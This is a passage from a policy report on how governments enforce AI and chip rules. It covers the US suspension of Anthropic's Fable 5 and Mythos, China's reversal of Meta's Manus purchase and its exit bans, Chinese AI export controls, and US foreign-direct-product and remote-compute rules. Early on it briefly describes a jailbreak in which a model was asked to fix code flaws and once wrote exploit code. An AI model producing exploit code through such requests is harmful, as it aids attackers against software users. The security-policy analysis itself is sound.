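Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The worry had some basis, since Anthropic had held back an earlier version of Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought the company had brought the order on itself by publicising its model as a kind of weapon until a government believed it.

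Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order. The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and the flaws it found were minor and already known. In later tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model that Anthropic tried could write such code too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

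If those results are right, Amazon's technique gave Chinese intelligence nothing it could not get from a Chinese model. The results come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, but Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government may have feared more broadly that filters which had failed once would fail again and expose the full abilities of Mythos. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. Kessler said the order rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and declined to say whether Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. The government has not published this evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's results.

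No one had published a standard that either side could apply. Lutnick did not say how much hacking ability a public model could have, or name a test that Fable 5 had failed. The four members of Congress asked what the criteria were for lifting the restriction and whether Commerce had judged other companies' models the same way. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter". Rasser argues that the lack of a standard process was a failure even if the government's technical case was sound, and wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers and a range of milder remedies. Kessler was not persuaded and told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

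Anthropic conceded that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on the first measure, because many weaker models could match the result. A standard like this might have led to an order to fix the problem instead of a worldwide shutdown.

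Without a standard, many people looked for a political explanation. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly did not plan to impose similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities. The order may have been retaliation, or officials may have panicked over a frightening report. Its withdrawal after 18 days fits panic a little better, but a published test would have made both explanations easier to check.

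### What reach achieved without a safety test

Anthropic obeyed within hours, though it thought the order was wrong on the facts and the order's legal basis was doubtful. The company was willing to fight the government and was already challenging the Pentagon's label in court, but defying this order would have been ruinous. Its headquarters and chief executive are in San Francisco, it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. An official could have detected a breach by asking a colleague abroad to log in. In the earlier formula, the chances of detection and action were both near one, and the penalty would have far exceeded a few weeks' revenue from the two models.

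This is strong evidence for one part of the claim that reach matters more than rule content. A government with power over a company changed its conduct overnight without any safety standard, while companies complied late and unevenly with the detailed promises they had made in Seoul. But the order did contain a clear command, "Supply no foreign person without a licence", which a company can follow and an official can check. If Lutnick had written only that Fable 5 must be made safe by Monday, a long argument about the meaning of "safe" might have followed. The order lacked a test of danger that companies could use to predict when to expect such a command and what would end it.

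The lack of a test affected what the government gained from the order. The most concrete fix was a filter against a technique whose results weaker models could match, and the filter now interrupts some harmless work. Anthropic's promises of early access may be more valuable, although they build on nearly two years of joint testing. Enforcement reach secured Anthropic's compliance, but it is much less clear that it improved safety.

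The order also affected companies that had received no public order themselves. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI described this as a short-term step at the government's request. In July Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. Companies that declined voluntary testing therefore faced a possible penalty. Since nobody has published what would trigger it, a developer's safest course is to keep officials happy, which may not mean fixing the most dangerous flaws.

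### Developers outside the United States

The shutdown was worldwide only because Anthropic controls every route to its models. Customers in London and Tokyo lost access because an American company cut them off, so Lutnick needed no power over them. Sending the same letter to Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi K2.7, would have achieved very little, because Moonshot has no comparable need to obey the Commerce Department and the Chinese government would have no reason to enforce the order. The US government might try to restrict the chips or rented computing power that such a company uses, but that would be slower and less certain. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, Lutnick could not have recalled the model with a letter.

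The case confirms that a government can bind a developer in its own country, which few people doubted. It does not show that the United States could hold a Chinese developer to an international agreement, or that Britain could hold an American developer to one.

Using the power to order models offline may even reduce that power. Axios reported that the withdrawal weakened the cyber defences of American allies. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, mocked a policy of selling advanced chips to China while denying Britain the best American models. A foreign bank or ministry that has lost a model without warning has a reason to keep a second supplier outside American control, and Chinese companies are the obvious candidates. If enough customers switch, the next American order will affect fewer of the people it is meant to stop.

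## China's exit bans and the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

In March 2026 China imposed exit bans on two founders of Manus, a company headquartered in Singapore, barring them from leaving China. A month later it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, and Meta has since given up control of the company. Unlike the order against Anthropic, which bound a company in its home country, this one changed the conduct of two companies based abroad.

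Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as web research and report writing with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan and launched Manus in March 2025. Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, according to *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a client note from the law firm O'Melveny. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. Some Chinese technology companies make such moves to escape conflicting Chinese and American restrictions. Meta bought Manus on 29 December for about $2 billion, up from its last valuation of about $500 million.

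Several Chinese ministries opened a joint investigation within two weeks, according to 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, in the Chinese magazine Southern Window. The exit ban followed in March. Outsiders know of it only through press reports that cite unnamed people. According to those reports, the two founders had travelled to Beijing to meet regulators. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to reverse it.

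### How the order reached Singapore and California

The NDRC's decision was a single sentence and gave no reasons. O'Melveny infers the legal basis from the office that issued the decision, which administers China's security reviews of foreign investment. Under rules from 2021, that office can review any direct or indirect foreign investment that may affect national security, even if nobody notified it of the deal, and can prohibit the deal. It had never used this power to undo a completed purchase.

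Officials had considered other laws. Export controls and data-transfer rules gave them no power to reverse a change of ownership. Merger control allowed a reversal, but the competition regulator would have had to find evidence of harm to competition and publish its reasoning. The security review was faster and did not require the NDRC to explain its decision.

Manus's move to Singapore did not protect the deal, because the NDRC did not treat the place of incorporation as decisive. Its order referred to Meta's purchase of the Manus "project" rather than of a named company, which O'Melveny takes as a sign that Beijing meant the Chinese business behind the Singaporean company. 荣 quotes a research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, which disparagingly called the founders' strategy "洗澡式出海", or going abroad by taking a bath, meaning washing off one's Chinese origins.

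China's authority to make the rule gave its officials no power to seize shares from Meta or enter an office in Singapore, but they could stop Manus's two founders from leaving China. Buyers of a young AI company pay largely for its team and what the team knows, so the exit bans made Manus worth much less to Meta. The bans also gave the founders a strong reason to want the deal reversed, once that looked like their way out. China could bring about both effects without help from any foreign court.

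It is unclear how much the exit ban contributed to the reversal. Meta also had revenue to protect. Although its social networks are blocked in China, Chinese companies advertising to customers abroad supplied about a tenth of its revenue in 2024. The timing also suggests that the ban was not enough by itself, since Meta began cutting Manus off in June, three months after the ban but only about five weeks after the order. Most likely the ban kept the key people in place while officials decided what to do, and then discouraged defiance of their decision. The case is good evidence that China's leverage as a whole influenced a foreign buyer, but weaker evidence about the effect of exit bans in particular.

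The order is about as extreme a case as there can be for comparing reach with rule content. Meta insisted that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", and nobody had published a rule from which it could have learned otherwise in advance, but it still gave way. The command was easy to understand, as Lutnick's had been in June.

### How far Meta has undone the purchase

From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reported that Meta also told its own employees to phase out Manus, and that the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back.

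On 11 August Manus told its users that it was separating from Meta "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". It gave some of them until 23 August to copy data they had generated since 29 December, the day of the purchase, which it would then delete, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By the start of September the founding team of Xiao Hong, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao was running Manus again as an "independent agent lab". China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026), a digest of another outlet's report, describes the ownership as unresolved and mentions talk of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, becoming the largest shareholder.

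Meta has given up control of the business, but it is unclear who owns it or how much of its money Meta will recover. If Meta paid $2 billion and the founders raise $1 billion, Meta would lose the other $1 billion unless the investors who sold to it return part of what they received. That would be a heavy loss for obeying an order given in one unexplained sentence, though it is small relative to Meta's total revenue.

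Part of the deal cannot be reversed. Meta had already merged Manus into its operations by April, and its engineers cannot unlearn what they saw in those months. Beijing stopped an American company from owning Manus but has not brought the company back to China, and it is still based in Singapore.

### The border rules in force since September

The founders' ban came before China had a rule written for cases like theirs. The Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012 already let government departments stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security or interests, a ground broad enough for almost anyone with valuable knowledge. On 31 July 2026 the government published a more specific set of State Council rules, 19 articles long, which took effect on 15 September. The official summary, 新华社's *李强签署国务院令 公布《国务院关于出境入境管理的规定》* (2026), lists these grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen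 from leaving:

- The police have detained the person for obtaining travel documents by fraud or for crossing the border illegally.
- The person has committed offences abroad that endanger national security and interests.
- The person has broken rules on export control or on the import and export of technology, in a way that may endanger the security of China's industry or technology.

An exit ban for offences abroad lasts from six months to three years, starting when the person returns to China, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report. The report describes the technology-related ground for a ban as similar but gives no separate duration for it.

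Because the last ground uses the word "may," officials need only show that a transfer could cause harm, not that it did. The ground also depends on other rules, so it widens whenever the Commerce Ministry adds an item to its list of controlled technologies. An engineer who takes unpublished training methods to a subsidiary in Singapore could be free to travel one year and barred from leaving the next, even if the border rules stay the same.

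The Cyberspace Administration of China told the public that the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers. Trivium, a consultancy, saw them as a further sign that China is serious about stopping the transfer of key technology and know-how. Both can be accurate, because the government decides which transfers are illegal.

### Travel limits on people who have broken no rule

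According to press reports based on anonymous sources, the authorities have imposed much wider restrictions, limiting foreign travel by AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies, and in some cases by their relatives. None of the grounds in the official summary of the September rules would cover someone merely for working at an AI company or being married to someone who does. If the reports are right, officials are therefore relying on the vaguer 2012 law or on informal pressure through employers.

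Similar accounts go back to early 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both outlets also relied on unnamed sources. Several independent reports over more than a year make it likely that some limits exist, but they don't establish how many people the limits cover, who decides, or whether a person can refuse.

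The restrictions on relatives, if real, would extend China's reach the furthest. China's border police cannot stop a researcher who has settled in California, but a travel ban on the researcher's parents in Hangzhou would give the researcher a reason to listen to officials there.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones at all. In Announcement No. 48, the Commerce Ministry invited comments until 15 November (商务部, 2026).

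The draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions, according to 荣:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of computation.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The draft also restricts models of any size trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", and prohibits the export of those trained on "core data", a more sensitive class. It sets separate thresholds for agents, including the ability to break a job into a chain of 20 or more steps with specified success rates and the ability to run 60 or more agents at once. The draft prohibits the export of such an agent if it is mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It also prohibits exporting AI technology that generates malicious code, and restricts technology that uses AI to help find software flaws.

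The thresholds for computation and parameters are as clear as rules in this field get, and 10²⁶ FLOP is the lower end of the reference band that GCSP found in both Chinese and American drafts. The top-ten condition is much less clear, because a model's rank depends on which ranking is used and changes when a competitor releases something better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the parameter threshold, but 荣 places it in the world's top ten, so only the exemption for published models keeps it outside the controls.

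Whether a qualifying model needs a licence depends on how it leaves China. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson explained the distinctions in an interview reported by the Xinhua news agency (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Officials consider whether restricted technology itself moves from China to another country.

| How a restricted model reaches foreigners | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
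| A foreign party buys or licenses the technology, or takes control of the company | Licence needed |
| The developer installs the model on servers abroad | Licence needed, but automatic where the risk is manageable, as on the developer's own overseas cloud |
| The developer publishes the model's weights in future | Automatic licence |
| The weights or methods are already public | No control |
| Foreigners use the model through a programming interface (API), website, app or online software service | No control |
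| A light version runs on the user's own device | No control |

The Chinese draft concentrates on who owns and holds the technology and does not restrict its users. A foreign army could send prompts to a restricted Chinese model without breaching these controls, but a foreign company could not buy the laboratory that built it. Lutnick's June order did nearly the opposite, since it covered foreigners who only used Anthropic's models online.

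#### Registration until the final list

The licensing system will begin only when the ministries issue a final catalogue. Until then, exporters must register before they export any of the listed technologies, including in deals already under way on 16 October. The announcement lists four triggers for registration: transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, a change that brings its owner or controlling party under foreign control, and any other case where the ministry sends a notice requiring it. The exporter reports the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price.

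The third trigger describes the Manus sale almost exactly. If it had applied in December 2025, and if officials had accepted that the technology was still Chinese after the move to Singapore, the parties would have had to report the deal before closing it. Beijing could then have intervened without ordering Meta to undo the purchase. The fourth trigger gives the ministry a flexible power that resembles the American is-informed letter, though the ministry can use it only to demand information.

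Registration has not been burdensome so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered within a week, then released models openly and licensed them abroad, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The account has an interest in presenting the rules as gentle, but both releases were public and could be checked. The article also quotes lawyers who took part in the consultation. They said that officials had adjusted the technical thresholds in response to companies' comments, and that companies now want clearer instructions on how to apply them.

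The announcement itself specifies no penalty for failing to register. The border rules may supply one, since an unregistered transfer arguably breaches technology export rules. If officials judged that the transfer might endanger technological security, they could keep the executive who signed the contract in China for months or years. No public case shows them doing so yet.

### Could an exit ban enforce a safety rule?

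None of these measures requires a developer to test a model, limit its computing power or report an accident. The ministry's spokesperson did give safety as one aim, including keeping AI "always under human control", and the ban on exporting malicious-code technology fits that aim. Otherwise the controls depend more on who owns the technology than on how dangerous it is. A company can train a model with ten times the threshold, test nothing and sell access worldwide without an export licence. If it publishes the weights, which can never be recalled, it gets the licence automatically. The controls become strict when a foreigner wants to buy the technology, although selling it to a single careful buyer may well be less dangerous than selling access worldwide or publishing the weights.

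Using exit bans to enforce a safety duty would require only a small legal change. The State Council could add a provision to its border rules barring the chief executive of any company training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP from leaving China until a state laboratory has finished testing the model. This penalty has an advantage over a fine because a company can pay its executives' fines or budget for them, but it cannot serve a travel ban for them. For a founder with investors in Singapore and children at school in London, two years without travel may be worse than any fine a regulator would plausibly impose.

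The ban would do little to help officials detect violations, however. They would still have to know how large the training run was, and an executive who expected to be barred from leaving would have a new reason to understate it. The ban also punishes a person without stopping the conduct, since a founder who cannot leave China can still order the release of an untested model.

China has more direct tools than exit bans for enforcing rules on AI developers within its borders. Since 2023 the Cyberspace Administration has required a security assessment before companies offer many generative AI services to the Chinese public, and it can suspend services that break the rules. Chinese authorities can also fine a company, close its data centre or arrest its managers. An exit ban therefore adds rather little when the developer and its computers are both in China. It adds most in a case like Manus,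 where the company has moved abroad but its key people have returned to China or never left.

China would usually be enforcing an international agreement against its own companies at home, so the doubt is whether it would want to. The Manus case offers slight reassurance, because it shows that Beijing was willing to give up foreign investment and annoy a large American company to keep control of a technology. But Beijing was pursuing its own advantage, and the same motive could lead it to shield a Chinese laboratory that was ahead.

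#### People outside its reach

Exit bans don't affect OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as long as the people who run them stay out of China. The September rules allow bans on technology grounds only for Chinese citizens, and a ban can stop only those who are in the country, which many are not. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that 47% of the world's leading AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, while only 28% worked there. The figures are four years old and some of those researchers have since returned, but they suggest that a large share of the people China trained can avoid a ban by staying abroad.

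China can also put pressure on foreign companies in other ways, such as by listing firms that Chinese companies may not deal with and by controlling rare-earth exports. These measures restrict supplies and sales, and do not require anyone to be in China.

#### The cost in talent and legal protection

An exit ban keeps skills at home in the short run, but over time it may drive them away, because young researchers may choose to work abroad before they become valuable enough to be barred from leaving. O'Melveny expects the Manus order to have a chilling effect on foreign deals involving AI businesses with Chinese origins, wherever they are now based. Investors who cannot count on selling a company will pay less for a share of it. A founder could respond by registering and hiring in Singapore from the first day, instead of moving after the product succeeds. A doctoral student in Toronto could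 decide not to return to China. There is no good measure yet of how many people have made such choices, and well-funded Chinese laboratories give researchers a reason to stay or return.

People under exit bans have little protection. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, reported in 2023 that many people learn of their ban only when they try to leave, and that bans are often very difficult to challenge. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees everyone the freedom to leave any country, including their own, and permits only restrictions that are provided by law and necessary for aims such as national security. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has not ratified it. A rule that lets officials stop someone from leaving because a transfer "may" endanger an industry's security would have trouble meeting the necessity test, and limits on a relative who has transferred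 nothing would be even harder to justify.

Other governments would find the tool hard to copy for the same reason. The US Supreme Court held in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) that the right to travel is part of the liberty a citizen cannot lose without due process. American judges can take passports from criminal defendants awaiting trial, but prosecutors must first bring a charge, and breaking a voluntary safety commitment is not a crime.

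## The foreign direct product rule, from Huawei to rented computing power

An exit ban works only on people inside China, but American export law can block a sale between two foreign companies even when the goods never enter the United States. It does this through the foreign direct product rule, which applies that law to some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment.

### When a foreign chip counts as American

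American export regulations cover foreign-made goods in two main ways. The older and simpler is the *de minimis* test. Under this test, a product is subject to US law if controlled American parts, software or technology make up more than a certain share of its value. The threshold is normally 25%, but it is 10% for a few embargoed countries.

The foreign direct product rule concerns how the product was made, and American content is irrelevant to it. A seller works through three steps:

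1. Did the maker use listed American technology or software, or a plant whose major equipment derives from such technology? For chips, the list includes design software and the know-how behind chipmaking machines.
2. Does the rule cover this product, buyer or destination? One version of the rule covers sales involving particular companies, and another covers AI chips above a certain performance.
3. If both answers are yes, the product is subject to US law, and the seller needs the same licence as an exporter in Texas would.

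Suppose a Swedish company designs an AI chip, a foundry (a contract chip factory) in Taiwan makes it, and a data centre in Shenzhen buys it for $10,000. The chip contains $300 worth of controlled American components, or 3% of its value, so the sale would not need an American licence under the *de minimis* test. But the foundry etched the chip with machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research, two Californian companies, and the chip is fast enough to count as advanced. The sale therefore needs a licence under the foreign direct product rule, although no American has bought, sold or handled the chip. The rule would not apply if the foundry had used only equipment free of listed American technology. As far as outsiders can tell, no foundry yet makes chips this advanced without American machines.

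Regulators measure a chip's speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The main threshold for data-centre chips is 4,800.

Foreign factories obey the rule mostly because they depend on American suppliers and customers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, needs American machines, spare parts, software and service engineers to run its plants, and American customers such as Apple and Nvidia provide well over half of its revenue. Losing those suppliers and customers would hurt TSMC more than turning down any Chinese order.

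A determined home government can still obstruct enforcement. In 1982 President Reagan used an early form of this control to stop European companies supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, the companies shipped, and Reagan lifted the restrictions that November. Taiwan, which relies on the United States for its defence, has never tried anything similar.

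### Huawei

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, to the Entity List, which names foreign parties who may not receive controlled items without a licence. Huawei could no longer put Google's apps on its new phones, but it could still get its best chips, which its own engineers designed and TSMC made in Taiwan. The chips had little enough American content to pass the 25% test.

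A year later Commerce extended the foreign direct product rule to chips designed by Huawei and made in foreign factories with American equipment. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May 2020 and stopped deliveries in September. Huawei could still buy ready-made chips designed by other companies, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, so in August Commerce extended the rule again to cover almost any chip made with listed American technology if the seller knew Huawei was involved. Officials licensed sales of some older products, including Qualcomm's chips for 4G phones.

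Huawei's annual reports show what followed:

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | American restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | No general ban on supplying Huawei |
| 2019 | 859 | Entity List from May |
| 2020 | 891 | Foreign-made chips cut off from September |
| 2021 | 637 | First full year of the cut-off |
| 2024 | 862 | Cut-off still in force |

Huawei's revenue fell 29% in 2021, and its revenue from consumer products roughly halved. Part of the drop came from the sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in late 2020, but Huawei sold Honor largely because it could no longer get chips for the brand's phones.

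Washington had the same aim in 2019 and 2020, but Huawei suffered badly only once the rule covered its main foreign supplier, TSMC. Few cases isolate the effect of enforcement reach so well. This one also shows that drafting matters. TSMC already depended on American machines in 2019, so the United States could have restricted TSMC's sales to Huawei then, but it had not written the rule to cover them.

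Huawei's recovery shows the limits of that power. In August 2023 it released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC almost certainly used American machines, many of them bought before the controls tightened, so its sales to Huawei needed a licence just as TSMC's did. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, told Congress in 2024 that SMIC had "potentially" broken the law. But SMIC was already on the Entity List and had the Chinese government's support, so it had much less to lose than TSMC.

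TSMC's compliance also had a gap, because a manufacturer can be willing to comply and still not know who its customer is. In 2024, analysts who took apart one of Huawei's AI processors found a chip made by TSMC. It matched a design TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese company that denied any business with Huawei. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies later put the number of such chips at more than two million.

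### What the chip controls have done to China's computing power

In October 2022 the United States went from targeting one company, Huawei, to targeting all of China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 rule, which covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The revision was necessary because the 2022 limits depended partly on how fast chips exchanged data, and Nvidia had designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower links but nearly the same computing speed. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test and adopted a measure called total processing performance (TPP).

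Since then, policy on sales to China has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had made to fit the 2023 limits, and a few months later it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further by letting exporters apply, case by case, to sell chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, which is faster than the H100. Beijing also became an obstacle to sales. Chinese officials had discouraged purchases of the H20, and in February 2026 Nvidia told investors it had earned nothing yet from licensed H200 sales and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

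Smugglers supplied some of the chips that exporters could not legally sell to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little is known about the trade. In a joint statement, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) said that seventeen people had been charged in six investigations under the current administration, over chips worth billions of dollars. Those charges probably reflect both better enforcement and more smuggling.

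China's own chips are improving but remain scarce. Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though some private estimates were several times higher. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's output that year was about 5% of Nvidia's, and that the share would fall to about 2% by 2027 as Nvidia grew faster. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that the newest chips from Huawei and Cambricon perform 55% to 75% below the H100, so a Chinese company needs between 2.2 and 4 of them to match one H100, as well as more electricity and networking. AI chips also compete with phone and car chips for SMIC's limited capacity.

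The controls have therefore denied China a great deal of computing power, and the gap is much wider than it would be if Nvidia could sell freely. But they have not kept Chinese developers away from the frontier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is among the world's ten best models by the ranking 荣 used. Better algorithms, distillation, stockpiled chips and smuggling all help to explain this, and so does renting chips, which is legal.

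### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to receive advanced American chips, even at their foreign subsidiaries. The withdrawal of a Biden-era rule left companies unsure whether this requirement still applied, so BIS restated it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, needed a licence to ship H100s to an office in Singapore but could rent H100s from a Malaysian company without one, because BIS regarded cloud computing as a service and not an export.

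Garcia Herrero, drawing on the Institute for Progress, reports that rented foreign capacity makes up about 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the demand for this capacity goes to South-East Asia, so data centres there supply roughly 15% of all the computing power that Chinese companies use.

An interim final rule on this trade took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Such a rule applies at once, and the agency takes comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January. Oddly, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, sets out the rule's main parts.

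**Data centres.** Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one site or across sites networked to work as one.

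Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, for example through an approved designer. The new rule leaves them fewer ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. These checks should catch cases like Sophgo's.

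The threshold is low enough that a data centre crosses it by serving Chinese companies with about 760 H100s (12 million divided by 15,800) or about 330 of Nvidia's later B200s. At a typical 40% efficiency, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule covers much smaller operations than frontier training. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use, although these can run on the same chips.

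BIS attached the duty to the chip rather than declaring that renting is an export, so a supplier may not deliver a chip for this use and an owner may not switch one to this use later. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, this narrows the bureau's old position on cloud computing without overturning it. Building a covered chip into a foreign server does not release it from the rule under the *de minimis* test. The rule also covers computing power that reaches a Chinese company indirectly, such as through an intermediary, as 박 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준*.

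The method is weakest for chips already in place. If a data centre in Johor installed its H100s two years ago and has served ByteDance since, there may be no new delivery to forbid. The rule gives such operators until mid-February to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Being denied the next generation of chips would matter a lot to a company that plans to expand, but very little to one that plans to run its existing machines until they wear out.

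Lenders reacted before that deadline. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though nobody had reported a cancelled deal. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that capital had become more selective but had not fled. A source in Shanghai thought that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built. Two weeks is too short to tell which of them is right.

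Even complete success would have a limited effect on China's total computing power. If Chinese companies lost the 15% of their computing power that comes from South-East Asia, and their remaining capacity doubled every year, they would make up the loss in about three months. The real setback would be larger, because much of the growth was expected to come from renting, and because rented American chips are better for training than most of the chips China makes.

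### How the United States would find and punish a breach

A Malaysian operator might tell its supplier that it will rent no more than 700 H100s to Chinese customers, then rent them 1,000, or 15.8 million TPP. An inspector could count the machines on site but couldn't tell from the count whether a Chinese company or a bank in Kuala Lumpur was using them. To prove a breach, investigators would need contracts, payment records or logs that show who the customers are and who owns those customers.

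The rule puts much of this work on companies. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres, foundries and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect ownership. BIS has few staff to do this itself. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that it had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia.

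The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how an investigation runs. Commerce noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and opened an investigation into possible export control violations, according to the joint statement. The allegation, Mustaffa reports, is that Nvidia chips went on to China. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company together with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side. On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six related companies in the region on the Entity List, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. No court has found that Megaspeed broke the law.

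The Americans could inspect the company only because Singapore let them in. Singapore's police found no offence but warned Huang and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). A breach of American export law is not automatically a crime in the country where it happens. Seventeen months passed between the inspection and the blacklisting, while Nvidia's own refusal to sell came much faster. The blacklisting came shortly after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over a relationship with Huang and the case became a public scandal. This timing suggests that embarrassment helped prompt it, though investigators may have needed the seventeen months to collect evidence.

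The penalties are heavy on paper. According to *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (曾, 2026), BIS can impose a civil fine of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, for each violation. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and BIS can also bar a company from all trade in items under US export law. If the Malaysian operator's 1,000 chips cost $30 million, the maximum civil fine would be $60 million. At $2 per chip per hour, the chips earn at most $17.5 million a year, so the fine would exceed three years of revenue.

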